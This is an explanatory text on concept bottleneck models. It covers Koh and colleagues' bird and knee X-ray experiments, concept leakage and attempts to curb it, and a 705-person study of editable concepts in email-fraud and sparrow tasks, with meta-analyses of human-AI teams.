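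## Bird and knee X-ray classifiers whose concepts a person can correct

The font tool searches for concepts in a model that is already trained. A concept bottleneck model includes named concepts from the start, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape.

Computer vision researchers had built models of this kind by 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but neural networks that go straight from image to answer soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and gave it its present name. They wanted to know whether such a model could match an ordinary network's accuracy, and whether correcting its concepts would improve its answers.

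### Two predictors in a row

The first part of the model, the concept predictor g, takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and produces a value for each concept. The second part, the answer predictor f, turns those values into an answer:

> answer = f(g(x))

The answer predictor never receives the photograph, so everything it uses has to pass through the concepts, which form the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues built this bottleneck by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer, but the trained model needs only the photograph.

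They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from the values that g predicts, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, by minimising (answer error) + λ × (concept error).

The number λ sets how much weight joint training gives to the concepts. If λ is very large, the result resembles sequential training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has as many units as there are concepts. At values in between, joint training can shift the concept predictions slightly away from their labels if this makes the answers more accurate.

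### One correction, step by step

Suppose a birdwatcher photographs a small brown bird, and the answer predictor scores it as a possible Savannah sparrow with these invented weights:

> score = −1.2 + 2.0 × (striped chest) + 1.0 × (white throat) − 1.5 × (warm-coloured chest)

Each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability.

The concept predictor detects only the white throat. The score is −1.2 + 1.0 = −0.2, which gives a probability of 0.45. The birdwatcher zooms in and sees faint stripes on the chest, which was in shadow. She changes "striped chest" from 0 to 1, which raises the score to −1.2 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 1.8 and the probability to 0.86.

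She didn't need to know what a Savannah sparrow looks like. Interventions are most useful when people find the concepts easier to judge than the answer, and many people would find stripes easier to recognize than a species of sparrow. She could also work out from the weights that adding stripes would raise the score by 2.0, whatever the other entries were. This works because f is a weighted sum, as it was in Koh and colleagues' bird model. Their knee model used a small neural network for f, in which the effect of one concept can depend on the others. When they replaced that network with a weighted sum, corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

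An intervention changes the model's entry for the bird without implying anything about causes. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling in a knee may be a useful sign of arthritis without causing it, so correcting the entry for swelling could improve the diagnosis even if reducing the swelling wouldn't treat the arthritis.

### The bird and knee experiments

The bird data were 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers had labelled each photograph with 312 attributes, of which Koh and colleagues kept 112. The knee data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients with or at risk of arthritis, and had 36,369 X-ray observations from 4,172 patients. The model predicted how severe the arthritis was on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts describing bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space.

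The table shows the errors before any corrections. The knee figures are root mean square errors, which measure the typical distance from the true grade and give large misses extra weight.

| Model | Birds: wrong species | Knees: error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the ordinary network. The sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird photos, the joint model's accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network's, while the other two bottleneck models were more than 6 points behind.

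Koh and colleagues used a simplified case to explore why concepts might save data. If all the relationships are linear and the training set is very large, they showed that

> (excess error with concepts) / (excess error without) ≤ ((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input measurements, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the answers and the concepts. Excess error is error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. With 10 concepts, 1,000 measurements, and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answers, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1, or 0.1, so the concepts would cut the excess error by at least 90 per cent. Networks that read X-rays are far from linear, but the formula suggests that concepts help most when they are few and reliable.

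Concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and put each species on its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, compared with 48 to 50 per cent for the bottleneck models. A concept such as "black wing" belongs to many species, so it had appeared against many backgrounds during training.

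Correcting concepts reduced errors on both tasks. For the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues always corrected the concepts in the same order, starting with those that had helped most in a separate set of X-rays. For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the possible wing colours, and chose the groups at random. They had to correct several groups to reduce the error substantially.

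Correcting the concepts could change which model was most accurate. On knee X-rays, the independent model was the least accurate of the three before corrections but the most accurate after all ten concepts were corrected, because its answer predictor had learned from true concept values. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 in a joint knee model, so that training heavily favoured accurate answers over accurate concepts, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly less accurate.

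### Corrections from the answer key

In these experiments, a program made the corrections by replacing the model's predictions with labels from the datasets. No person looked at the images and corrected the model, so the results show what happens when every correction is right.

The bird experiment made correction especially easy. Crowdworkers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they recorded every crow as having black wings. The program then "corrected" a bird's wing colour by looking up the colour typical of its true species. It did this only for parts visible in the photograph, but a birdwatcher would have to judge the wing she saw, which might look pale because of age or bad light. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that this made the results optimistic.

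Radiologists had graded the knee concepts, except joint space narrowing, only in patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. Replacing the model's prediction for one of these concepts with a recorded zero could therefore reveal that radiologists had never found arthritis in that patient, which is close to giving the model the answer.

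A single radiologist supplied most of the knee concepts, while two had read each X-ray for the overall grade. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might achieve complementarity, but said more careful studies with people would be needed to show it. In later studies, lay people and dermatologists have used concept-based models.

### Concept leakage

The joint knee model that got worse when corrected is an example of concept leakage, in which concept values carry information about the answer that their names don't describe. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) and showed that it makes the concepts misleading to read.

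Leakage is possible because most concept bottleneck models pass on a probability for each concept (a soft concept), such as 0.93 for "fur", instead of a yes or no (a hard concept). In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) imagine a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't separate them. But during joint training, the concept predictor can learn to give cats a slightly higher value for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse. The answer predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two values.

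With invented numbers, the model might work like this:

| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Cat score: 40 × (fur − tail) | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Dog, after a person confirms the fur | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Either, after a person confirms both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Before anyone intervenes, the model classifies both animals correctly and both concept entries look correct. If someone then confirms that the dog has fur, the model's answer changes to "cat". If they confirm both concepts, its answer is no better than a guess. The confirmations are true, but they overwrite the small differences that the answer depended on.

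A correction can also have no effect, as when the mushroom app kept answering "edible" after the forager corrected the gill colour. This happens when the answer depends on information that the correction doesn't change.

One way to measure leakage is to compare the model's accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the surplus:

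> leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from true concepts, 0)

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the best possible accuracy from fur and tail is 50 per cent. A model that scores 95 per cent must get the extra 45 points from other information. However, a model can leak and still score below the limit, so a result of zero doesn't rule out leakage.

### Attempts to stop it

Passing on only hard concepts and training the two parts independently removes the decimals that carry the leaked information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an early recommendation that reduces accuracy because the two parts can't adapt to each other. Sequential training stops the concept predictor from learning from the answers, but this is not enough to prevent leakage. The predictor may still be less certain about the tails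 of cats than of dogs, and f can learn to use that difference.

Havasi and colleagues traced the lower accuracy of hard concepts to two causes. First, the list of concepts may leave out something the answer depends on. They measured this with a completeness score, which divides the information about the answer in the concepts by the information in the concepts and image together. A score of 1 means that nothing is missing. The concepts "fur" and "tail" would score 0 for telling cats from dogs. To supply missing information, they let the model learn a few extra unnamed yes-or-no concepts. The user can include these when accuracy matters most, or leave them out when the named concepts have to account for the whole answer.

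The second cause is that ordinary models predict each concept separately, so they can give an animal both fur and scales. Havasi and colleagues had their model predict concepts in sequence, using earlier ones to predict later ones. When a person corrects "scales", the model can then update "fur" as well. They reported accuracy close to that of leaky models, with much better responses to corrections. The method was slow, and Makonnen and colleagues describe a later model that avoids this sequence by learning how all the concepts vary together.

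The extra unnamed concepts are a compromise. Koh and colleagues had already warned that if information can bypass the concepts and still affect the answer, a person can't cleanly correct a single concept, because the information that bypasses it may include that concept too.

### The argument for allowing some leakage

By 2026 most researchers in the field regarded leakage as a fault to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. In the knee data, for example, Koh and colleagues dropped eight concepts, including cysts, because too few X-rays showed them. If a cyst affects the grade, a model without leakage cannot take it into account.

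He proposes aiming for "benign" leakage, in which the extra information makes up for what the named concepts leave out and stays separate from the part of each concept that a person edits. A correction then changes only that concept. In the cat and dog model, "fur" would hold only fur, and ear shape would go into a separate value.

To encourage this, he adds a term to training that measures the answer error when every concept has its true value. This trains the model to give good answers after people have corrected it. In one of his models, the term added only about 10 per cent to the training time.

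He tested the idea on the bird data with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independent model without leakage identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values identified 73.3 per cent, predicted the named concepts about equally well, and improved when he corrected them. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, nearly as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0.

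This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it sometimes does, and several leaky models in his tests barely responded to corrections until he added the training term.

The evidence that people can still understand such a model is weaker. It was about 26 points more accurate than the model restricted to the same 22 concepts, so much of its accuracy must come from the 500 unnamed values, even if few of them rank in the top five. People checking the concepts can't read those values. He replies that with an incomplete list, a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers either. But such a model's answers follow entirely from the entries on the screen, so although it is wrong more often, a person can trace why.

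He also leaves safety concerns aside, including what happens when new images differ from the training images. He cites *Avoiding leakage poisoning*, his 2025 paper with colleagues, as evidence that leakage may severely weaken interventions on such images. This could happen if the unnamed values depend partly on the lighting in the training photographs. They may then be wrong for photographs taken at dusk, and the birdwatcher has no entry to correct. One of the models in that paper kept the named and unnamed parts of each concept separate, and its training included a term much like the one he now recommends.

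### A test with invented robots

Nobody knows exactly which concepts determine the answer in real data, so it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the list of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an invented task. Its models sort pictures of robots into "Glorps" and "Drents", which the researchers defined by a rule based on features such as foot shape and knees. An ordinary network got 88 per cent right.

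The models saw only six of the ten foot shapes during training. One concept list contained the concepts in the true rule, including whether the feet were pointy or flat. Another contained the concepts annotators would probably have written down after seeing the training pictures, with a separate one for each of the six foot shapes. Two more lists came from automatic methods, discussed below. The corrections were again simulated and always accurate.

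| Source of the concepts | No corrections | Up to one concept corrected | All uncertain concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Annotators' list | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Annotators' list, labelled by an AI model | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |

The model overtook the ordinary network after one correction when it used the true concepts. It did not overtake it with the annotators' list, even after every listed concept was corrected, because a correction can't add a missing concept. Forty per cent of the test robots had a foot shape that wasn't on the list. With all the listed concepts corrected, the model classified 77 per cent of these robots correctly, compared with 92 per cent of the others.

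Skirzyński and colleagues tried three designs that allow leakage, and none of them beat the ordinary network with the annotators' list, even though the missing information is visible in the picture. One design, a concept embedding model, represents each concept with a long list of numbers instead of a single value. Those numbers recorded whether an unfamiliar foot was pointy or flat, since a simple classifier trained on the unfamiliar robots could read this from them with 99 per cent accuracy. But a classifier trained on the familiar robots managed only 30 to 90 per cent, so the model's own answer predictor, which had also learned from familiar robots, could make little use of this information. One would expect leakage to be least reliable in this kind of situation, because the test data differ from the training data in the very feature that is missing.

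### Who labels the concepts

Labelling concepts multiplies the work of building a dataset. The bird dataset needed about 3.7 million judgements to cover 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs. Few such datasets exist, so researchers reuse the same ones. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models used the bird photographs, but they consider the dataset's labels noisy and see no clear practical reason to correct its concepts.

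Labellers also have to mean the same thing by a concept as the people who will use the model. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) makes this a condition for calling a model interpretable. If the labellers called a reddish-brown belly "red" and the birdwatcher does not, her correction will fit her own meaning of "red" but not the one the model learned.

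To save labour, many researchers now use a language model to suggest concepts for each possible answer, and a model such as CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, to label the concepts in each picture. This can fail badly, as the last two rows of the robot table show. When CLIP labelled the concepts on the annotators' list, giving the model the true value of every uncertain concept reduced its accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent a coin toss would give.

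Skirzyński and colleagues found the reason by "correcting" each concept with the model's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. This added no new information, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had been relying on the exact probabilities, as in the cat and dog example. Accuracy also fell after corrections on two real datasets.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to tie automatically generated concepts more closely to the image. A language model proposes the concepts, but a concept counts as present only if an object detector can locate it in the picture. Their model was on average about 4 points less accurate than CLIP when both were adapted to the same classification task.

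*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) does without a fixed list of concepts. A vision-language model describes the image, a program deletes species names and similar giveaways, and a separate text classifier chooses the answer from the description. A person can intervene by editing the text. The paper describes the design as free of leakage because the classifier never receives the image and can't influence how the captions are written. This does prevent the two models from developing a code that people can't read. But a captioning model that recognises a Savannah sparrow might mention the yellow eyebrow such birds usually have, even if the photograph doesn't show it, and deleting the species name would not remove that clue.

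Some software that uses language models to make routine decisions now has a similar structure. A developer writes a fixed set of questions, the language model answers them, and a rule turns the answers into an action. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that this is a concept bottleneck model with the questions as its concepts. A person can therefore correct an answer and rerun the rule, but the quality of the questions still limits the quality of the decision.

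### Which concepts to ask about, and how many

A person with time for one correction should check the concept most likely to change the answer, which depends on how much the concept matters and how likely its entry is to be wrong. In the sparrow example, "striped chest" has a weight of 2.0 and "warm-coloured chest" has a weight of −1.5. If the first entry has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and the second a 40 per cent chance, checking the first would move the score by 0.1 on average and checking the second would move it by 0.6. The birdwatcher should check the colour first, even though it has the smaller weight. Skirzyński and colleagues used a similar rule, choosing the concepts most likely to change the prediction. With the true concepts, nearly all the benefit came from the first correction.

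The calculation also has to account for how accurately the person can judge the concepts. In another version of the test, a simulated expert was right about each concept 80 per cent of the time. Correcting one concept per robot raised accuracy from 84.5 to 88.6 per cent, but correcting all the uncertain ones raised it only to 86.0. The additional corrections probably replaced some entries that the model had got right.

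A language model used as a source of corrections was also about 80 per cent accurate overall, but it achieved only 11 per cent of the gain from perfect corrections, against 42 per cent for the simulated expert. Most of its errors were about whether the robot had knees, the concept the classifier also got wrong most often. A helper's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much they will improve the answers, because the improvement depends, as with complementarity in general, on the helper being right where the model is wrong.

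Removing an unreliable concept from a classifier's rule can make a person's corrections less useful. The classifier could detect knees no better than chance, so when Skirzyński and colleagues forced it to ignore them, it became more accurate without corrections. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 before. A developer who tested the model only without corrections would choose the version that a person could improve less.

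Adding concepts makes the list more complete, but also gives a person more to check. Koh and colleagues' bird models got about 3 per cent of their 112 concepts wrong. That is three or four errors for a typical bird, and the birdwatcher wouldn't know which concepts were wrong. At five seconds per concept, checking all of them would take more than nine minutes. Grouping them into 28 questions, such as "What colour is the wing?", would cut this to under two and a half minutes, which is still long for one bird.

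When the answer requires every concept to be right, small errors accumulate quickly. Skirzyński and colleagues also built models to check Sudoku grids using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If each concept has an error rate of ε, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among m concepts is

> 1 − (1 − ε)^m

If a model gets each of 27 concepts wrong independently 1 per cent of the time, it gets at least one wrong 24 per cent of the time. When the images were made harder to read, accuracy on each concept fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of grids with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

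A very long list of concepts can also stop being a bottleneck. Suppose an ordinary network summarises an image with two numbers, a and b, and its answer depends only on a. Someone labels the sum, a + b, "striped" and the difference, a − b, "furry". The labels are meaningless, but adding the two values and halving the result still gives a, and therefore the original answer. The same thing can happen with any sufficiently large set of concepts, even random ones, as Shi and colleagues note, so high accuracy is then no evidence that the names are right.

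For this reason, researchers increasingly compare models' accuracy when only about five concepts can contribute to each answer. Shi and colleagues' model averaged 71.1 per cent on four sets of images under this limit, 2.5 points above the best earlier method. A person can read five concepts in a few seconds, but has to be able to recognise whichever ones come up, because they vary with the image and the candidate answer.

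## A test with 705 people judging emails and sparrows

In the bird, knee and robot experiments, computer programs corrected the concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) instead studied what people do with such models. Its two experiments had 705 participants, far more than an earlier study by Furby and colleagues, which had 13 lay people in each group.

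In one experiment, people decided whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they decided whether ten photographs showed Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned people to four versions of each task:

- No support: the person saw only the email or photograph.
- Label only: the person also saw the model's answer.
- Visible concepts: the person saw the answer and six concepts, in blue if the model had detected them and in grey if it had not.
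- Editable concepts: the person could also click on a concept to switch it on or off and see whether the answer changed.

Both models were concept bottleneck models, which computed their answers from the six concepts. Time pressure, a warning about a problem and a request to open an attachment counted towards fraud. News from an existing service, a procedural tone and a request for a reply counted towards a legitimate email. A warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides suggested a Le Conte's sparrow, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest suggested a Savannah sparrow.

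The researchers chose two tasks that differ in how familiar they are and how easy their concepts are to judge. Most people have seen suspicious emails, but they may disagree about whether a message has a "procedural tone". Most can see whether a sparrow's chest has stripes, although few can tell the two sparrows apart. When two of the researchers separately marked the concepts in the test items, they agreed on 90 per cent of the bird concepts and 74 per cent of the email concepts. Participants were surer of their answers about emails, giving the highest confidence rating to 25 per cent of the emails and 12 per cent of the birds.

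In ordinary tests, the email model was right 92.3 per cent of the time and the sparrow model 81.4 per cent. For the experiments, Bogani and colleagues selected items so that each person saw eight that the model got right and two that it got wrong. Participants received no feedback, but the five most accurate in each version won £5.

The researchers also removed the senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address would have let people spot a fraud without using the concepts. This made the effect of the concepts easier to measure, but it also took away information that people would normally have had and the model did not. Such information helps a person and a model together do better than either alone.

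### Accuracy in the four versions

| | No support | Label only | Visible concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

With the emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none. With the sparrows, both concept versions were significantly better than no support, while the label alone was not.

When Bogani and colleagues compared the versions directly, neither concept version was significantly better than the label alone in either experiment. This doesn't show that they were equally good. For the sparrows, based on the published statistics, the estimated odds of a right answer with editable concepts were about 1.4 times the odds with the label alone. The 95 per cent interval ran from roughly 0.9 to 2.1, so the result is compatible with no benefit or a large one.

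Some of the concept groups' advantage over people with no support may have come from the instructions. Everyone in the sparrow experiment saw three example photographs of each species, but only the two concept groups also read a list of the features that distinguish them, with pictures showing where to look. Someone who has just read that Savannah sparrows have striped chests can use that fact without consulting the model. A group with the list but no AI would have shown how much the list helped.

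The experiments also had no group that saw the model's confidence. In Bansal and colleagues' study, confidence alone worked about as well as explanations, so the label on its own is a fairly weak baseline.

### When the model was wrong

The strongest evidence for checking comes from the emails the model got wrong. People who could see the concepts judged 68 per cent of these correctly, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label. The difference was just significant (p = .047, against the usual threshold of .05). If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 4.7 per cent of the time.

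But each person saw only two such emails, drawn from a pool of six. People with editable concepts saw the same information, and their advantage over the label-only group was smaller and not significant.

The result also didn't recur with the sparrows. The published averages imply that when the model misidentified a bird, people identified it correctly about 55 per cent of the time with the label alone, 50 per cent with visible concepts and 69 per cent without any support. These differences were not significant, but they suggest that some people over-relied on the model, accepting a wrong label when they would otherwise have got the bird right.

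With the sparrows, the concepts seemed to help by getting people to accept right answers. The table converts the results to 100 sparrows, of which the model would get 80 right. The counts come from rounded percentages, so they may be off by about one.

| Version | Person right, model wrong (of 20) | Person wrong, model right (of 80) | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 11 | 12 | 79 |
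| Visible concepts | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Editable concepts | 12 | 9 | 83 |

Participants didn't give an answer before seeing the model's answer, so the data can't show who changed their mind. Sorting the cases as Campagner and colleagues do would require an initial answer from each participant.

### What people edited

People were more likely to edit a concept that the model had got wrong than one it had got right. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and 5 per cent of the right ones. In the email experiment, they changed 22 per cent and 9 per cent.

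They still left most of the mistakes unchanged, partly because about a third never edited anything (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the sparrows). If the mistakes were spread evenly among them, the people who did edit changed about half of the wrong sparrow concepts and about a third of the wrong email concepts.

People correctly identified 88 per cent of the sparrows for which they edited a concept and 79 per cent of the others. With the emails, editing made no significant difference (82 and 83 per cent). Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help more when the task feels difficult and the concepts are easy to identify. The two tasks differed in both respects, so the experiments can't show whether one matters or both do.

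Another possible explanation is that the two models differed in how much editing their concepts could help. Given the true concepts, the sparrow model identified all 59 test birds, so a thorough editor could have fixed every mistake. That perfect score was almost inevitable, because the dataset assigns the same concepts to every bird of a species. The email model scored 93 per cent with the true concepts, compared with its usual 92.3 per cent, so even perfect editing would hardly have improved its overall accuracy.

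People identified sparrows more accurately when they edited the concepts, but this doesn't prove that editing helped. They chose when to edit, and may have done so when they were paying attention or when the bird's features were clear. The instructions also asked them to correct the concepts even if they agreed with the model's answer. Someone who had already recognised a Savannah sparrow might therefore have switched on "striped chest" just to correct the concepts, without needing the model's new answer.

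The display also hid some of the basis for the model's answers. It showed both a faintly detected stripe and an obvious one in blue, though they contributed different amounts to the answer. Clicking the concept switched it fully off, and clicking again restored its original value, so a person who could plainly see the stripes had no way to switch the concept fully on.

### Removing the people who never edited

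Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable concepts can improve on the label alone if people actively use them. When they removed the 30 people who had never edited a sparrow concept, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The difference from the label-only group's 79 per cent then became just significant (p = .049).

Removing these people undoes the random assignment, which should have given both groups similar shares of patient and impatient people. The label-only group also included people who would never have clicked on a concept, but they had no concepts to click on, so the researchers couldn't identify and remove them.

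Suppose editing has no effect on accuracy, and two thirds of the people in each group are careful and get 85 per cent right, while the others get 70 per cent right. Both groups average 80 per cent. If only the careful people try the editing feature, removing everyone else from the editable group raises its average to 85 per cent, so editing appears to add 5 points.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain why this kind of comparison can produce an error of any size, in either direction. In their example, a school randomly assigns students to a civics class to see whether it makes them more likely to vote. If researchers compare only students who show little interest in politics afterwards, those who took the class will tend to be the hardest to interest, because the class has already raised the others' interest.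 A class that increases voting can then appear to reduce it. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals, 35 made this mistake by selecting or adjusting their data using something the treatment could have affected.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to edit may have been more motivated. They argue that this is unlikely to explain the whole sparrow result, because removing the non-editors from the email experiment did not produce a comparable improvement.

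The paper's tables weaken this reply. Removing the people who didn't edit raised the odds ratio for a right answer with editable concepts, compared with the label alone, from 1.15 to 1.41 for the emails and from 1.39 to 1.91 for the sparrows. The email difference remained non-significant, but it also grew, even though editing had no detectable benefit in that task. We would expect this if the people who edited were simply more careful.

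Motivation may also have mattered more with the sparrows. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38 per cent of the people they recruited for the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 9 per cent for the emails. They suggest that unfamiliar birds may have been less engaging. If so, removing the least engaged people could raise accuracy more with the sparrows even if editing had no effect in either experiment. The reply makes self-selection somewhat less likely to be the whole explanation, but it gives no estimate of how much editing itself contributed.

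A fairer test of editing compares everyone who had the editable version with everyone who had the visible one, since both versions showed the same concepts. People scored 83 per cent with the editable version and 82 per cent with the visible one on the sparrows, and 83 per cent with both on the emails. With the sparrows, 35 per cent of the people who could edit never did. If the option made no difference to them, a one-point average gain would mean a gain of about 1.5 points for those who edited. The experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from zero, and the gain is much smaller than the 7-point gap between the people who edited and the label-only group.

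The results for these editors also don't clearly show that editing helps people catch the model's mistakes. The editors were significantly more accurate than the label-only group only on birds that the model got right. Bogani and colleagues attribute the rise in overall accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent mainly to birds that the model got wrong, where accuracy rose from 60 to 65 per cent. On the birds the model got right, accuracy rose only from 89 to 91 per cent, but there were four times as many of them, so they contributed about 1.6 points to the overall rise, compared with about 1 point from the birds it got wrong.

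The attention checks may have biased the results in the opposite direction. Of the 196 people who failed them in the sparrow experiment, 130 had no support, 38 had the label only, 19 had visible concepts and 9 had editable concepts. If people failed because they were careless, excluding them left fewer careless people in the label-only group than in the editable group, which could hide a benefit of editing. But Bogani and colleagues suspect that people with no support missed the instructions in the checks because they were less used to reading text on the screen.

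The researchers also stopped assigning people at random after the first 400 and placed the remaining 151 in whichever groups needed more people. They report that the results did not change when they analysed only the first 400. This check addresses the non-random assignment but not the uneven exclusions.

### Confidence and trust

Editable concepts made people more confident in their judgments of the sparrows than no support did, raising the median rating from 3 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 6. No other difference in confidence between versions was significant in either experiment.

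Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the versions. After excluding people who made no edits, Bogani and colleagues found that the group with editable concepts agreed less than the label-only group with one of eight statements, that the system could do the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for emails was 3.5 with editable concepts and 4 with labels only, and for sparrows it was 4 and 5. They suggest that using the concepts may have undermined trust, but people who already doubted the model may have been more inclined to edit. The statement was true for the items shown, as the model got 80 per cent right, while people without support got 76 per cent right for emails and 73 per cent for sparrows.

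Wrong concepts may lead people to reject a right answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrows that the model identified correctly, each additional wrong concept reduced the odds of accepting the model's answer by about 28 per cent among people with visible concepts. There was no such decline among people who could edit the concepts. The difference between the two trends was just significant (p = .042), although neither trend was significant by itself. Perhaps people are reassured when they correct a concept and see that the answer stays the same.

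### Whether the teams beat the model

In both experiments, people with concepts scored 82 or 83 per cent, more than either the model or people without support. These scores suggest complementarity, but Bogani and colleagues compared the groups only with one another, so they did not test whether any group was significantly better than the model.

The 3-point lead over the model is uncertain. The 86 people with editable sparrow concepts made 860 judgements. If these were all independent, the standard error would be roughly 1.3 points, and the lead would be a little more than two standard errors. The true uncertainty is larger because each person made ten judgements and everyone judged photographs from the same set of 20.

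The email teams would probably have done worse than the model in ordinary use. The results imply that people with visible concepts accepted about 87 per cent of the model's right answers and rejected 68 per cent of its wrong ones. If they did the same when the model was right 92.3 per cent of the time, they would score between 85 and 86 per cent. This estimate is rough, because the researchers chose emails that were harder than average and people might defer more to a better model. But it shows that the apparent complementarity depends heavily on the test including extra model mistakes.

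### Results from other experiments

Complementarity is uncommon in other studies too. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference as a number of standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that studies with different measures could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

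The average combines very different results. The combination usually beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one study they cite, which used the same interface for several tasks, people scored 55 per cent at detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent.

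In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, the model did better than people working without support. A loss is the usual result in that situation, so the small gains with concepts are encouraging. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving people explanations or the AI's confidence, and suggested that researchers focus less on both.

The type of task also mattered. The average effect of combinations was negative when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though the positive average was not significantly different from zero. The losses may also have been smaller in more recent work. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

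Experiments with newer AI have not confirmed such an improvement. In October 2026, the same three researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 54 experiments, because most studies never measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

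Unlike the earlier analysis, *AutoAnalysis* found that people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. This doesn't show that explanations caused the larger improvement, since studies with explanations may differ in other ways, or that explanations help people beat the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also excludes simple classifiers like those Bogani and colleagues used.

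Dividing the task between the person and the AI looks more promising. In *AutoAnalysis*, it was associated with better results compared with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. In the earlier analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain was not significant.

Concept interfaces could divide the work this way, with the person judging the concepts and the model predicting the answer from them. Bogani and colleagues instead scored people's final answers, so their published results don't show whether the model's answers were more accurate than people's own after people edited the concepts.

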